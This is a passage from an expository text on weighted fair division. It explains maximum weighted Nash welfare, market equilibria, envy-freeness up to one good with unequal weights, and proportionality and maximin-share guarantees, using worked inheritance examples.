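| Ben | 0.375 | 1.5 |

Ann is indifferent between the fields. She spends 8/3 on X and her remaining 1/3 on a quarter of Y. Ben spends his whole budget of 1 on the other three quarters of Y.

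Both guarantees also follow from the market. All the goods together cost $W$, so agent $i$ could have bought a fraction $w_i/W$ of every good, and must value its own bundle at least as much as that share. Agent $j$'s bundle costs $w_j$, so it gives $i$ a value of $u_i(A_j)/w_j$ per unit of money, which cannot exceed the $u_i(A_i)/w_i$ that $i$ gets from its own bundle. The economist Hal Varian introduced the equal-budget version of this market, and Caragiannis and colleagues explain that it rules out envy because everyone can afford everyone else's bundle. With unequal budgets, Ben can afford only a third of Ann's bundle, and weighted envy-freeness means that he does not prefer that third to his own bundle.

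The prices also explain why Ben gets all the benefit of the trade. An agent who buys some of every good must get the same value per unit of money from each, so the prices are proportional to that agent's values and the agent's budget buys exactly the proportional share. Ann is in this position because her budget exceeds the price of X. Ben's values are not proportional to the prices, so he can concentrate his spending on the field that gives him more value per unit of money.

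This may not be the fairest way to share the benefit. If Ann got all of X and 4/7 of Y, the utilities would be about 2.57 and 0.86, and each heir would have one seventh more than their proportional share. This division is also Pareto optimal and free of weighted envy, and a weighted form of the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would select it. The two guarantees therefore set a minimum for each agent but do not single out the weighted product. Preferring MWNW here requires another reason, such as the independence condition in Nash's theorem or the appeal of common prices.

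### Finding the optimum

General methods for convex programs can get arbitrarily close to the optimum in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. For additive valuations, an exact answer is also possible. Garg, Taherijam and Vazirani (2026) note in *A Strongly Polynomial Algorithm for Arctic Auctions* that the program has a solution in rational numbers whenever the weights and values are rational, even though the objective contains logarithms.

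One way to find it is to adjust prices, raising the price of a good when buyers want more of it than there is. *Competitive Equilibrium in Labor Economies through the Lens of Goods and Chores* (Chaudhury, Kroer and colleagues, 2026) traces this principle to the economist Léon Walras. It works as follows on the two fields.

1. Start with a price of 1 for each field. Ann wants to spend all her 3 on X, which is three times the available amount. Ben spends his 1 on Y and buys all of it.
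2. Raise the price of X to 2. X and Y now offer Ann equal value, so she can spend 2 on X and her last 1 on Y. That leaves 2 in total chasing Y, whose price is only 1.
3. Raising the price of Y alone would send Ann back to X, so raise both prices by the same factor. When the factor reaches 4/3, the prices are 8/3 and 4/3, and the two budgets exactly cover them.

Keeping the number of price changes small is difficult when there are many agents and goods. Devanur, Papadimitriou, Saberi and Vazirani published the first polynomial-time algorithm of this kind in 2008. In 2010, James Orlin published a strongly polynomial one, meaning that the number of arithmetic operations depends only on the number of agents and goods, not on the size of the weights and values. Chaudhury and colleagues still list as an open question whether a linear program, which would have no logarithms or other curved functions,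 can describe the same equilibria.

Garg, Taherijam and Vazirani extend Orlin's method to an auction, designed for the government of Iceland, that let people exchange blocked offshore assets. Bidders in that auction use real money and may keep some of it, so they stop buying when a unit of money brings less than one unit of utility. When heirs divide an estate, their budgets have no use outside the division, so each heir spends their whole budget.

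### Fairness between groups

Weighted envy-freeness compares one agent with another, but two agents might jointly feel that a third has too much. Hoefer and colleagues extend the guarantee to groups. Let $S$ and $T$ be any two groups of agents, possibly overlapping, with total weights $w_S$ and $w_T$. An allocation $A$ satisfies weighted group fairness if the members of $S$ cannot take all of $T$'s goods and divide them into bundles $A'_i$ such that

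$$u_i(A'_i) \ge \frac{w_T}{w_S}\, u_i(A_i) \quad \text{for every } i \text{ in } S,$$

with a strict inequality for at least one member.

For the three investors, let $S$ be Bob and Charlie, with a total weight of 2, and let $T$ be Alice, with a weight of 3. Alice's weight is 1.5 times theirs, so they should expect to value her hours more than their own. They have a complaint only if they could divide her hours so that each got at least 1.5 times his present utility and one of them got more than that.

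The definition covers all the standards used so far. It becomes weighted envy-freeness when each group has one agent, weighted proportionality when $S$ is a single agent and $T$ is everyone, and Pareto optimality when both groups are everyone. The proportional split of the fields is not Pareto optimal, because Ann and Ben can improve on it by trading.

Hoefer and his co-authors first show that every fractional optimum is a competitive equilibrium. They price each part of agent $i$'s bundle at $w_i$ times its share of the bundle's value to $i$. Field X provides 2 of the 2.25 that Ann's bundle is worth to her, so it costs $3 \times 2/2.25 = 8/3$, as before. The slice argument then shows that no agent would get better value for money from any part of someone else's bundle than from their own purchases.

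In the second half of the proof, we assume that $S$ has a complaint and derive a contradiction. Agent $i$'s present bundle costs $w_i$ and gives $i$ the most value possible per unit of price. A bundle worth at least $w_T/w_S$ times as much to $i$ must therefore cost at least $w_i\, w_T/w_S$, and more than that for the member whose inequality is strict. Summed over $S$, the new bundles cost more than $w_T$. This is impossible, because they consist of $T$'s goods, for which the members of $T$ paid exactly $w_T$.

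Each member of a group uses their own valuation, so the members need not agree on what the goods are worth. Caragiannis and colleagues credit Berliant and co-authors with an earlier proof for equal weights, which established group envy-freeness for cakes. Hoefer and colleagues also turn the fractional optimum into a lottery over allocations of whole goods.

### The same condition in communication networks

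Engineers know the optimality condition as weighted proportional fairness. In Princeton's *Lecture 15*, on congestion control, the rates $x_s$ at which users send data are proportionally fair if every other feasible set of rates $x'_s$ satisfies

$$\sum_s w_s\, \frac{x'_s - x_s}{x_s} \le 0.$$

Moving the weights to the right-hand side turns this into the condition for the Eisenberg-Gale program, with rates in place of utilities. With equal weights, it means the percentage gains from any switch total no more than the percentage losses.

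Suppose two links each have a capacity of 1. One long connection uses both links, and each link also carries one short connection. If the long connection gets a rate of $x$, each short one gets $1 - x$. With equal weights, the product $x(1-x)^2$ is largest when the long connection gets 1/3 and the short ones get 2/3 each. Raising the long connection's rate to 1/2 would increase it by 50% and reduce each short connection's rate by 25%, so the percentage changes add up to zero. If the long connection has weight 2, it gets 1/2. Maximising total traffic would cut off the long connection, because it uses capacity on two links to deliver one stream of data.

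In *Rate control in communication networks*, Frank Kelly describes two classes of algorithm that solve the network's problem. In one, links send congestion signals. In the other, the network sets explicit rates using shadow prices, another name for the multipliers. In the example with equal weights, each link has a price of 3/2. A short connection spends its budget of 1 on 2/3 of one link, and the long connection spends 1/2 on each of two links.

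### What the argument needs

The long connection's utility is not additive, since capacity on one link is useless to it without the same capacity on the other. Weighted proportionality still holds, because its derivation requires only that utilities be concave. A utility function is concave if a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their values, which allows for diminishing returns. Mixing two allocations therefore produces utilities at least as high as in the additive case, and the same optimality condition follows.

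For envy-freeness, the slice argument also assumes that a fraction $t$ of $j$'s bundle adds at least $t\,u_i(A_j)$ to what $i$ already has. This is true if utilities are concave and homogeneous, meaning that doubling a bundle doubles its value, as with shoes or links. Garg, Tao and Végh (2024), in *Approximating Competitive Equilibrium by Nash Welfare*, note that the optima are competitive equilibria for all such utilities, which Eisenberg proved in 1961.

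When people have diminishing returns, maximizing the weighted product can cause envy and give a different division from the market. Suppose Ann and Ben have equal weights and divide ten litres of oil. Ann values every litre at 1. Ben values the first litre at 10, because he needs it for cooking, and each further litre at 1. The product is largest when Ben gets one litre and Ann nine, with utilities of 10 and 9. But Ann's nine litres would be worth 18 to Ben, so he envies her. In a market with equal budgets, each would buy five litres. Maximizing the product gives Ben less because his utility is already high after one litre, so each further litre is a small relative gain for him.

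The envy has a limit. If $i$ gives up a fraction $t$ of their own bundle when the slice of $j$'s arrives, concavity guarantees a gain of at least $t\,(u_i(A_j) - u_i(A_i))$. Putting this into the slice argument gives

$$u_i(A_j) \le \Big(1 + \frac{w_j}{w_i}\Big)\, u_i(A_i).$$

With equal weights, no agent values another's bundle at more than twice the value of their own. Garg, Tao and Végh prove this bound using prices, and they construct cases similar to the oil example in which the ratio comes arbitrarily close to two.

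When maximising the weighted product no longer gives a competitive equilibrium, the maximum is easier to compute than an equilibrium. The Eisenberg-Gale program remains convex for all concave utilities, but finding a competitive equilibrium is PPAD-hard even when each agent's utility is a sum over goods and each good's value rises in a few straight segments. This hardness suggests that no efficient algorithm exists. An agent's utility may also differ greatly between equilibria. Garg, Tao and Végh show that, when utilities are sums of concave functions of the individual goods, maximising the weighted product gives every agent at least half the utility they would get in any equilibrium.

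The argument fails for chores, which agents would rather avoid, even when valuations are additive. The analogous program minimises the weighted sum of the logarithms of the agents' burdens. This sum is concave, so the problem is not convex. Chaudhury and colleagues report that the equilibrium prices can form several disconnected sets, and that nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for computing an exact equilibrium.

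The most important requirement is that agents can split the goods. If each field must go to one heir, the weighted product is largest when Ann gets X and Ben gets Y, at $2^3 \times 2 = 16$, compared with about 17.1 for the fractional optimum. The fractional optimum is always an upper bound for whole goods, although it can be a very loose one. With whole fields, Ann's utility is 2, less than the 2.25 she is due, and she envies Ben because $2/3$ is less than $1/1$. A quarter of Y would remove her envy, but Y can only be transferred whole, which would leave Ben with nothing.

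Prices do not always restore the result either. Babaioff and colleagues point out that no equilibrium exists if two agents with equal budgets both want a single indivisible good. If the price is within their budgets, both want to buy it, and if it is higher, neither can. Even when an equilibrium for indivisible goods exists, agents with unequal budgets may not all get their proportional shares.

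## Goods that cannot be split: how much envy can remain

When each good must go whole to one agent, some envy may be unavoidable, and the one-good standards limit how much is allowed. For equal weights, Caragiannis and colleagues proved that every allocation with the greatest product of utilities is Pareto optimal and envy-free up to one good (EF1). EF1 is WEF1 with equal weights.

EF1 and Pareto optimality are each easy to achieve alone. Agents who take turns picking their favourite remaining good always reach EF1. Each agent likes their own pick at least as much as anything the others take before that agent's next turn. Envy can therefore come only from goods that others took before the agent's first turn, and each rival took at most one of those. But the result can be wasteful. Suppose Ann likes a car and a piano equally, while Ben much prefers the car. If Ann picks first and takes the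 car, swapping the two goods would make Ben better off and Ann no worse off.

Several natural ways of finding an allocation that is both EF1 and Pareto optimal fail. Caragiannis and his co-authors show that maximising the sum or the minimum of utilities can violate EF1, and that the EF1 allocation with the largest sum or minimum may not be Pareto optimal. They first hoped to round the market equilibrium for divisible goods by giving each good to one of the agents who had bought part of it, but they found an instance in which every such rounding violates EF1.

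### Why the product limits envy

The proof for equal weights relies on moving a single good from one agent to another. Suppose agent $i$ envies agent $j$, and removing any one good from $j$'s bundle would not end the envy. Let $a = u_i(A_i)$ be the value $i$ places on its own bundle, and $b = u_i(A_j)$ the value it places on $j$'s. Among the goods in $j$'s bundle that $i$ values, choose the $g$ with the smallest ratio $u_j(g)/u_i(g)$, so that $j$ loses as little as possible relative to what $i$ gains. Let $x = u_i(g)$.

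The smallest ratio for a single good cannot exceed the ratio for the whole bundle, which is $u_j(A_j)/b$. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{u_j(g)}{u_j(A_j)} \le \frac{x}{b}.$$

Moving $g$ to $i$ therefore costs $j$ at most a fraction $x/b$ of their utility, and the product changes by a factor of at least

$$\Big(1 + \frac{x}{a}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{x}{b}\Big).$$

This is greater than 1 exactly when $a < b - x$, which is true because $i$ still envies $j$ after $g$ is removed. The transfer would raise the product, so the original allocation did not maximise it.

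The choice of $g$ removes $j$'s valuation from the calculation and leaves a condition on $i$'s valuation alone, as the slice of $j$'s bundle did for divisible goods.

### Unequal weights break the guarantee

Suppose Ben has weight 1, Ann has weight 10, and they inherit 15 identical bottles of wine. If Ben gets one bottle and Ann 14, the weighted product is $1 \times 14^{10}$. Giving Ben a second bottle would double his factor but divide Ann's by $(14/13)^{10} \approx 2.10$. Each further bottle would multiply Ben's factor by less and divide Ann's by more, so MWNW gives Ben one bottle.

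Ben then compares $1/1 = 1$ with $14/10 = 1.4$. Removing one of Ann's bottles lowers the second figure only to 1.3, so the allocation violates WEF1. Ben's envy disappears only after four bottles are removed.

Giving Ben two bottles and Ann 13 would have satisfied WEF1. Ben would have no envy, and although Ann would compare her 1.3 with Ben's 2, removing one of his bottles lowers the 2 to 1, which ends her envy. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues prove that every instance with additive valuations has an allocation that is both WEF1 and Pareto optimal, so whenever the rule violates WEF1 on such an instance, a different choice would have satisfied it.

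Allowing more removals does not help. Let Ann's weight be $k$ and let her hold $R$ bottles while Ben holds one. MWNW can leave Ben with his single bottle as long as

$$\Big(\frac{R}{R-1}\Big)^{k} \ge 2.$$

For large $k$, the largest such $R$ is about $k/\ln 2$, so Ann can hold about 1.44 bottles per unit of weight while Ben holds one. The gap is a fixed fraction of her weight, so more bottles must be removed to close it as her weight grows.

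| Ann's weight | Most bottles for Ann while Ben has one | Removals that Ben's envy requires |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 14 | 4 |
| 100 | 144 | 44 |
| 1,000 | 1,443 | 443 |

Chakraborty, Igarashi and their co-authors use such instances to show that no fixed number of removals is always enough, even for two agents with identical valuations.

### The weaker guarantee that holds

They then prove that every MWNW allocation is Pareto optimal and satisfies WWEF1, which allows either removing a good from $j$'s bundle or adding a copy of it to $i$'s.

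Suppose first that everyone has positive utility. Pareto optimality is immediate, because making one agent better off and nobody worse off would raise the product. For envy, choose $g$ as before and move it from $j$ to $i$. The weighted product changes by a factor of at least

$$\Big(1 + \frac{x}{a}\Big)^{w_i}\Big(1 - \frac{x}{b}\Big)^{w_j}.$$

The exponents make it harder to see when this is greater than 1. Bernoulli's inequality, $(1+z)^r \ge 1 + rz$ for $r \ge 1$ and $z \ge -1$, bounds a power below by a linear expression. We can apply it after taking a root that turns the smaller exponent into 1.

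**If $w_i \ge w_j$,** take the $w_j$-th root. Bernoulli's inequality applies to the first bracket, and the result is at least

$$\Big(1 + \frac{w_i}{w_j}\cdot\frac{x}{a}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{x}{b}\Big),$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when

$$\frac{a}{w_i} < \frac{b - x}{w_j}.$$

This inequality says that $i$ still envies $j$ after $g$ leaves $j$'s bundle. In an MWNW allocation it must be false.

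**If $w_i < w_j$,** take the $w_i$-th root. Now Bernoulli's inequality applies to the second bracket, and the result is at least

$$\Big(1 + \frac{x}{a}\Big)\Big(1 - \frac{w_j}{w_i}\cdot\frac{x}{b}\Big),$$

which is greater than 1 exactly when

$$\frac{a + x}{w_i} < \frac{b}{w_j}.$$

Here $i$ still envies $j$ after a copy of $g$ joins $i$'s own bundle, and an MWNW allocation again rules this out.

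The rule can fail WEF1 only when an agent envies someone with a larger weight, because removing one good always ends envy towards someone with an equal or smaller weight. Ending envy towards someone with a larger weight may require giving the envious agent a copy of a good instead. In the example with 15 bottles, Ann does not envy Ben, since she compares 1.4 with 1. Ben envies Ann, but with a copy of one bottle he would compare 2 with 1.4, so the allocation satisfies WWEF1.

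For very unequal weights, Bernoulli's inequality gives away a good deal, and the rule does better than WWEF1 requires. Set $w_i = 1$ and let $w_j$ be very large. If moving $g$ does not raise the product, the original expression implies that $b/w_j$ is at most about

$$\frac{x}{\ln(1 + x/a)},$$

which is always less than $a + x/2$. WWEF1 would allow $a + x$. An agent with a tiny claim can therefore envy one with a huge claim by at most about half of one good, measured per unit of the smaller weight. With $a = x = 1$, the formula gives the 1.44 bottles from before.

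### When someone must get nothing

When someone must end up with zero utility, the proof above still applies among the agents to whom MWNW gives positive utility. Nobody envies an agent with zero utility, because any good that agent holds that someone else values could have gone to that person instead.

The remaining case is an agent $i$ outside the group who envies an agent $j$ inside it. If $i$ valued two or more goods in $j$'s bundle, one of them could go to $i$ while $j$ kept something $j$ values, and the group would grow by one agent. The group is already as large as possible, so $i$ values only one good in $j$'s bundle, and removing that good ends the envy.

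WWEF1 is a weak guarantee when there are fewer goods than people. Suppose three heirs with weights 1, 1 and 100 all want the same two paintings. MWNW may give one painting each to any two of them, so the heir with weight 100 can end up with nothing. This allocation still satisfies WWEF1, because removing the one painting from either rival's bundle leaves that bundle empty.

### One transfer is enough

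When everyone has positive utility, the proof of WWEF1 uses only the fact that moving a single good from one person to another cannot increase the weighted product. Any allocation with this property therefore satisfies WWEF1, even if its weighted product is far from the maximum.

An allocation may not be Pareto optimal even if no transfer of a single good would raise the weighted product. Suppose Ann has weight 2 and Ben weight 1. Ann values the car at 3 and the piano at 1, and Ben values them the other way round. If Ann holds the piano and Ben the car, the weighted product is $1^2 \times 1 = 1$. Moving either good would leave someone with nothing and lower the product to 0, but swapping the goods would raise it to $3^2 \times 3 = 27$ and make both people better off.

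### How much is WWEF1 worth?

Chakraborty, Igarashi and their co-authors introduced WWEF1 because WEF1 can be too strict for agents with large weights. If two agents have weights of 1 and 100, removing one good from the higher-weight agent's bundle barely reduces the other agent's envy, and they argue that eliminating the rest may harm overall welfare.

The problem with WWEF1 is that it judges each pair of agents by the more lenient of two tests. Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong study a family of standards, WEF$(x, 1-x)$, that count a fraction $x$ of the good as removed from $j$'s bundle and the rest as added to $i$'s. Each standard uses the same $x$ for every pair. Chakraborty et al. prove that WWEF1 is equivalent to letting $x$ differ from pair to pair, and that it is strictly weaker than every standard in the family.

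Suksompong's instance with ten identical goods, nine agents of weight 1 and one of weight 100 shows how much weaker WWEF1 is than WEF1. WWEF1 allows each agent to receive one good, because removing a small agent's only good leaves the large agent nothing to envy. It also allows the large agent to receive all ten, because a small agent given a copy of one good would have a value of 1 per unit of weight, against $10/100$ for the large agent. Every number in between is allowed too, so WWEF1 does not determine what a fair division is in this instance.

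WWEF1 is more informative when there are two agents and many goods. If Ben and Ann have weights 1 and 100 and share 300 identical goods, WWEF1 requires that Ben get two or three, and his proportional share is about 2.97. So the theorem is reassuring when each good is a small part of what an agent is due, but satisfying WWEF1 is weak evidence of fairness when goods are few or some agents are due less than one good.

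### Could another formula do better?

MWNW fails WEF1, which is a reason to consider maximising a different function of the agents' utilities. For equal weights, *A Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare for Indivisible Goods* (Suksompong, 2022) studies additive welfarist rules, which maximise a sum $\sum_i f(u_i)$ for some increasing function $f$. It proves that if $f$ is differentiable, only the logarithm guarantees EF1, even for two agents. Maximising the sum of logarithms is equivalent to maximising the product of utilities.

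In his proof, one good has value only to the second agent, and EF1 forces the two agents to split the other goods equally. The smallest version has three goods.

| | Lamp | Clock | Mirror |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Ben | 9 | 10 | 10 |

The lamp goes to Ben because only he values it. EF1 then requires that Ann and Ben each get one of the other two goods. If Ann took both, Ben would have 9 and would still envy her after one was removed, since the remaining good is worth 10 to him. Maximising the product gives them one each, since $40 \times 19 = 760$ is more than $80 \times 9 = 720$. But maximising the sum of square roots gives Ann both, because $\sqrt{80} + \sqrt{9} \approx 11.9$ is more than $\sqrt{40} + \sqrt{19} \approx 10.7$. That rule gives more weight to Ann's second good because she uses larger numbers. To avoid such errors at every scale, $f$ must be the logarithm,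 the only function that increases by the same amount whenever utility is multiplied by a given factor, whatever the starting point.

Yuen and Suksompong (2023), in *Extending the Characterization of Maximum Nash Welfare*, drop the requirement that the objective be a sum and allow any function of the utilities that is continuous and strictly increasing when all utilities are positive. Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026), in *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, then weaken the fairness requirement to envy-freeness or proportionality up to $k$ goods, for any fixed $k$. The product is still the only rule that meets this requirement, even when all goods are identical. For any other such rule, however close to the product, no fixed number of removals is enough.

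These three papers do not cover unequal weights, but the last proof carries over with small changes. Suppose the weights are whole numbers, and a rule maximises some continuous, strictly increasing function $F$ of the utilities. Suppose the rule also satisfies WWEF1 whenever everyone can have positive utility.

1. Take $WL$ identical goods, with $L$ very large, and let each be worth $x_i/(w_iL)$ to agent $i$. WWEF1 allows the number of goods per unit of weight to differ by at most one between agents. Each agent $i$ therefore gets about $w_iL$ goods and a utility of about $x_i$.
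2. Because each good is tiny, other divisions come as close as we like to any positive utilities $y_i$ with $\sum_i w_i y_i/x_i = W$. The rule did not choose them, so $F(x) \ge F(y)$. This is the optimality condition from the Eisenberg-Gale program.
3. Raising agent 1's utility by a small fraction $\delta/w_1$ and lowering agent 2's by $\delta/w_2$ keeps that sum at $W$, so it cannot raise $F$. Repeating ever smaller steps of this kind, in either direction, shows that $F$ does not change as long as $u_1^{w_1}u_2^{w_2}$ stays the same.

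The same holds for every pair, so $F$ depends only on the weighted product. MWNW is therefore the only rule that maximises a function of the utilities and guarantees WWEF1. No rule of this kind can guarantee WEF1 for weights 1 and 10, because it would also satisfy WWEF1 and so have to agree with MWNW, which violates WEF1 in the 15-bottle example. Guaranteeing WEF1 requires a different kind of procedure, such as a weighted picking sequence.

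### When values are whole numbers

These uniqueness results depend on agents being able to use any scale for their values. In their earlier paper on additive welfarist rules, Celine and colleagues show that several other rules guarantee EF1 when all utilities are whole numbers. One is the harmonic rule, which gives an agent with utility $u$ a score of $1 + 1/2 + \dots + 1/u$.

The harmonic rule can choose an allocation with higher total utility than the product rule's choice. In the earlier instance with four agents and four goods, the product rule had to choose utilities of 4, 1, 1 and 1 over 4, 0, 3 and 4. The harmonic scores are about 5.1 and 6.0, so the harmonic rule chooses the second allocation, whose total utility is 11 instead of 7. Agent 2 gets nothing, but the allocation is still EF1. If a website asks users to divide points in whole numbers, EF1 alone is therefore not a reason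 to prefer the product rule to the harmonic rule. The product rule still has the advantage that its choice does not change when one person's utilities are rescaled.

*Weighted Envy-Freeness for Submodular Valuations* (Montanari, Schmidt-Kraepelin and colleagues, 2022) finds that when agents have unequal weights and every good is worth 0 or 1 to each agent, a version of the weighted harmonic rule satisfies WEF$(x, 1-x)$ for any chosen $x$. MWNW does not guarantee WEF$(x, 1-x)$ for any $x$, even when the goods are identical.

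In the 15-bottle example, suppose a rule values each additional bottle at the agent's weight divided by the number of bottles the agent already has. Ben's second bottle is worth $1/1$, more than the $10/13$ for Ann's fourteenth. His third would be worth $1/2$, less than the $10/12$ for Ann's thirteenth. The rule therefore gives Ben two bottles and Ann 13, which satisfies WEF1. This is consistent with the argument for the weighted product, which relies on agents valuing the same goods on different scales.

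### How often can agents avoid envy altogether?

One-good standards matter less if exact weighted envy-freeness is usually possible. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues compared random instances with equal weights to instances with weights of 1, 2, 3 and so on, and weighted envy-free allocations were almost always rarer with unequal weights. They drew values from uniform, exponential and log-normal distributions, and these allocations were rarest under the uniform one. The other two are skewed, so they produce more goods that one agent wants badly and the others hardly want, and these goods are easy to assign.

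The largest weight in these tests was only five times the smallest, so they provide little evidence about claims as unequal as 1 and 100. Manurangsi, Suksompong and Yokoyama (2025), in *Asymptotic Analysis of Weighted Fair Division*, study such unequal weights mathematically. They draw each agent's value for each good independently from a distribution between 0 and 1 whose density stays between two positive constants. For two agents whose weights have ratio $r$, a weighted envy-free allocation is likely to exist if the number of goods $m$ grows faster than $\sqrt r$, and unlikely to exist if $m$ grows more slowly.

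A rough calculation explains the square root. The agent with the smaller weight must get at least one good. The other agent values all the goods together at some fixed fraction of $m$, so that good must be worth at most about $m/r$ to her. The least valuable of $m$ random goods is worth about $1/m$, which is low enough when $1/m$ is below $m/r$, that is, when $m$ is above $\sqrt r$. If Ann's claim is 10,000 times Ben's, about a hundred goods are needed, up to a constant factor, although Ben's proportional share of them is only a hundredth of one good.

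With many agents and a fixed limit on the ratio between weights, weighted proportionality has a sharp threshold. The number of goods $m$ must exceed about $n/(1-\mu)$ to ensure that a proportional allocation is likely for any such weights, where $n$ is the number of agents and $\mu$ is the average value of a good. For values spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is $2n$ goods, compared with $n$ when weights are equal. In the hardest case, many agents have small weights and a few others are together due nearly everything. The agents with small weights need about $n$ goods, one each. The others are due about $\mu m$ in total value and need at least $\mu m$ goods, since no good is worth more than 1. There are enough goods for both groups only if $n + \mu m \le m$, which gives the threshold.

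A weighted envy-free allocation is likely to exist once $m$ is at least a suitable constant times $n \log n / \log\log n$. A weighted picking order then produces one, so there is no need to maximise the product.

Both the experiment and these theorems assume that agents' values are independent. Heirs often agree that the house is worth more than the furniture, and such agreement makes envy harder to avoid. The results also concern whether a fair allocation exists, while MWNW may choose a different one, even with equal weights:

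| | Rug | Vase | Desk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Ben | 10 | 40 | 50 |

If Ann gets the rug and the vase and Ben gets the desk, each receives goods worth 50 of their 100 points, and neither envies the other. But the product of their values is larger if Ann gets only the rug and Ben gets the desk and the vase, at $45 \times 90 = 4{,}050$ compared with 2,500. Ann then envies Ben, because she values his bundle at 55 and her own at 45.

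### When values do not add up

The WWEF1 guarantee also depends on additive valuations. A valuation is submodular if a good adds less to a larger bundle than to a smaller one, as when a second car is less useful than the first. With equal weights, an EF1 allocation exists for submodular valuations and for any others in which an extra good never lowers a bundle's value. Chakraborty, Igarashi and colleagues show that even WWEF1 can be impossible for submodular valuations when weights are unequal.

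Suppose Ben has weight 1 and values each of six identical cars at 1. Ann has weight 2 but needs only one car, so any bundle with at least one car is worth 1 to her.

- If Ben gets two or more cars, Ann compares at most $1/2$ with 1. Removing one of Ben's cars leaves him at least one, which she still values at 1, and a copy adds nothing to a car she already has. Her envy remains.
- If Ben gets one car, Ann has five. Removing one leaves Ben comparing 1 with $4/2 = 2$, and a copy leaves him comparing 2 with $5/2 = 2.5$. His envy remains too, and it is worse if he has no car at all.

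No allocation of all six cars satisfies WWEF1, and the same is true for any fixed number of removals or copies if there are enough cars. Giving each person one car and discarding the other four would satisfy it, but it is odd that wasting goods can make an allocation count as fair.

MWNW gives Ann one car and Ben five. This is sensible because Ann already has all the utility that cars can give her, so her envy towards Ben is not a reason to move any of them. In the proof of WWEF1, whenever an agent was envious, there was a good whose transfer would help that agent, but here there is none.

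Montanari and colleagues therefore propose counting only what $j$'s goods would add to $i$'s own bundle. By this measure Ben's cars are worth nothing to Ann, so she has no complaint. They prove that MWNW satisfies a version of WWEF1 based on these added values for all submodular valuations, extending an equal-weight result by Caragiannis and colleagues.

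## Proportional shares, maximin shares and seat quotas: where the rule falls short

Every MWNW allocation satisfies WWEF1, which compares agents two at a time. An allocation can pass every such comparison and still give an agent far less than their share of the whole estate.

Four heirs with weights 8, 1, 1 and 1 inherit four identical gold coins. If anyone goes without a coin, the weighted product of utilities is zero, so MWNW gives each heir one. The heir with weight 8 is due 8/11 of the coins, or about 2.91. One more coin would give her only two, so the allocation violates weighted proportionality up to one good (WPROP1).

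A larger estate does not always prevent a shortfall. With ten coins and weights of 97, 1, 1 and 1, the heir with the largest weight is due 9.7 coins but gets seven. Her loss grows with the number of heirs who have tiny claims, because each of them gets a whole coin.

### Two families of one-good standards

WPROP1 favours agents with large weights, so one might suspect that it is simply the wrong test for this rule. But the WEF$(x, 1-x)$ standards of Chakraborty, Segal-Halevi and Suksompong range from favouring small claims to favouring large ones, and a second family does the same for proportionality. In general, an allocation satisfies WEF$(x, y)$ if, for every pair of agents $i$ and $j$ where $j$ has any goods, some good $g$ in $j$'s bundle gives

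$$\frac{u_i(A_i) + y\,u_i(g)}{w_i} \ge \frac{u_i(A_j) - x\,u_i(g)}{w_j}.$$

WEF1 is WEF$(1, 0)$. The matching test for proportionality, WPROP$(x, y)$, requires that each agent $i$ who does not hold everything can find a good $g$ outside their bundle with

$$u_i(A_i) + y\,u_i(g) \ge \frac{w_i}{W}\big(u_i(M) - n\,x\,u_i(g)\big),$$

where $n$ is the number of agents. WPROP1 is WPROP$(0, 1)$. The factor $n$ is there because the good now leaves the whole estate, of which an average agent gets only one $n$-th.

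Under the test, agent $i$ can fall short of the proportional share by at most $(n x\, w_i/W + y)\,u_i(g)$. For an agent of average weight, this limit is $x + y$ times the value of the good. If $x + y = 1$, a higher $x$ therefore allows larger shortfalls for agents of above-average weight and smaller ones for those of below-average weight.

Any allocation that satisfies WEF$(x, y)$ also satisfies WPROP$(x, y)$. This follows from multiplying agent $i$'s envy condition towards each rival $j$ by $w_i w_j$ and adding up the results. WEF1 can still conflict with WPROP1, because WEF1 has $x = 1$ and WPROP1 has $x = 0$.

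MWNW fails even this weaker test. For every $x$ between 0 and 1, Chakraborty and colleagues construct an instance with identical goods in which every MWNW allocation violates WPROP$(x, 1-x)$. For $x < 1$ they use as many goods as agents, so that everyone gets one. If the agent with the largest claim is due $q$ goods, the test becomes $1 + (1-x) \ge q(1-x)$, which fails when

$$q > \frac{2-x}{1-x}.$$

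The bound is 2 goods for $x = 0$, 3 for $x = 1/2$ and 11 for $x = 0.9$. With enough agents, $q$ can exceed any of these.

For $x = 1$ the bound disappears, and the construction instead uses an agent with a small claim. In its smallest case, two heirs with weights 6 and 1 share ten coins. MWNW gives them nine and one, since $9^6 \times 1 = 531{,}441$ is more than $8^6 \times 2 = 524{,}288$. The small heir is due about 1.43 coins, and WPROP$(1, 0)$ requires that this heir get at least $(10-2)/7 \approx 1.14$, which is more than the one coin MWNW gives.

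This second kind of failure is mild. Most people would round 1.43 down to 1, and a standard that forbids this gives small claims special treatment. The heir with weight 8 has a much stronger complaint, because she is due 2.91 coins and gets only one.

### A claim that makes no difference

Babaioff and colleagues describe a case with three agents, two attractive goods and one unattractive one, in which the agent with the largest claim always gets the unattractive good. Suppose Carol and her two cousins inherit two paintings and a lamp. Carol values each painting at 1,000 and the lamp at 1. Each cousin values each painting at 1 and the lamp at 0. The weighted Nash product is positive only if each cousin gets a painting, so Carol gets the lamp, even if her claim is 98% and theirs are 1% each.

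The result depends on the cousins valuing the lamp at exactly zero. If one of them valued it at a millionth of a painting, giving him the lamp and Carol his painting would divide his factor in the product by a million but, with weights of 98, 1 and 1, multiply Carol's by $1000^{98} = 10^{294}$, so the rule would give her the painting. A cousin who likes the lamp a little therefore has a strong reason to report that he values it at zero.

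### Maximin shares when claims are unequal

Proportional shares may seem too demanding when the goods are few and large. When agents have equal claims, the usual alternative is the maximin share, which is the most value an agent can guarantee themselves by dividing the goods into $n$ bundles and receiving the one they value least. If three people share five identical goods, each person's maximin share is the value of one good.

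With equal weights, the product rule does fairly well on this measure. Caragiannis and colleagues prove that it gives every agent at least a fraction

$$\frac{2}{1 + \sqrt{4n-3}}$$

of the maximin share, and that no larger fraction holds in general. This is half for three agents and about a tenth for a hundred. Real cases look much better than the bound. In 1,281 divisions recorded on Spliddit, the product rule gave everyone their full maximin share more than 95% of the time, and nobody ever got less than three quarters of it.

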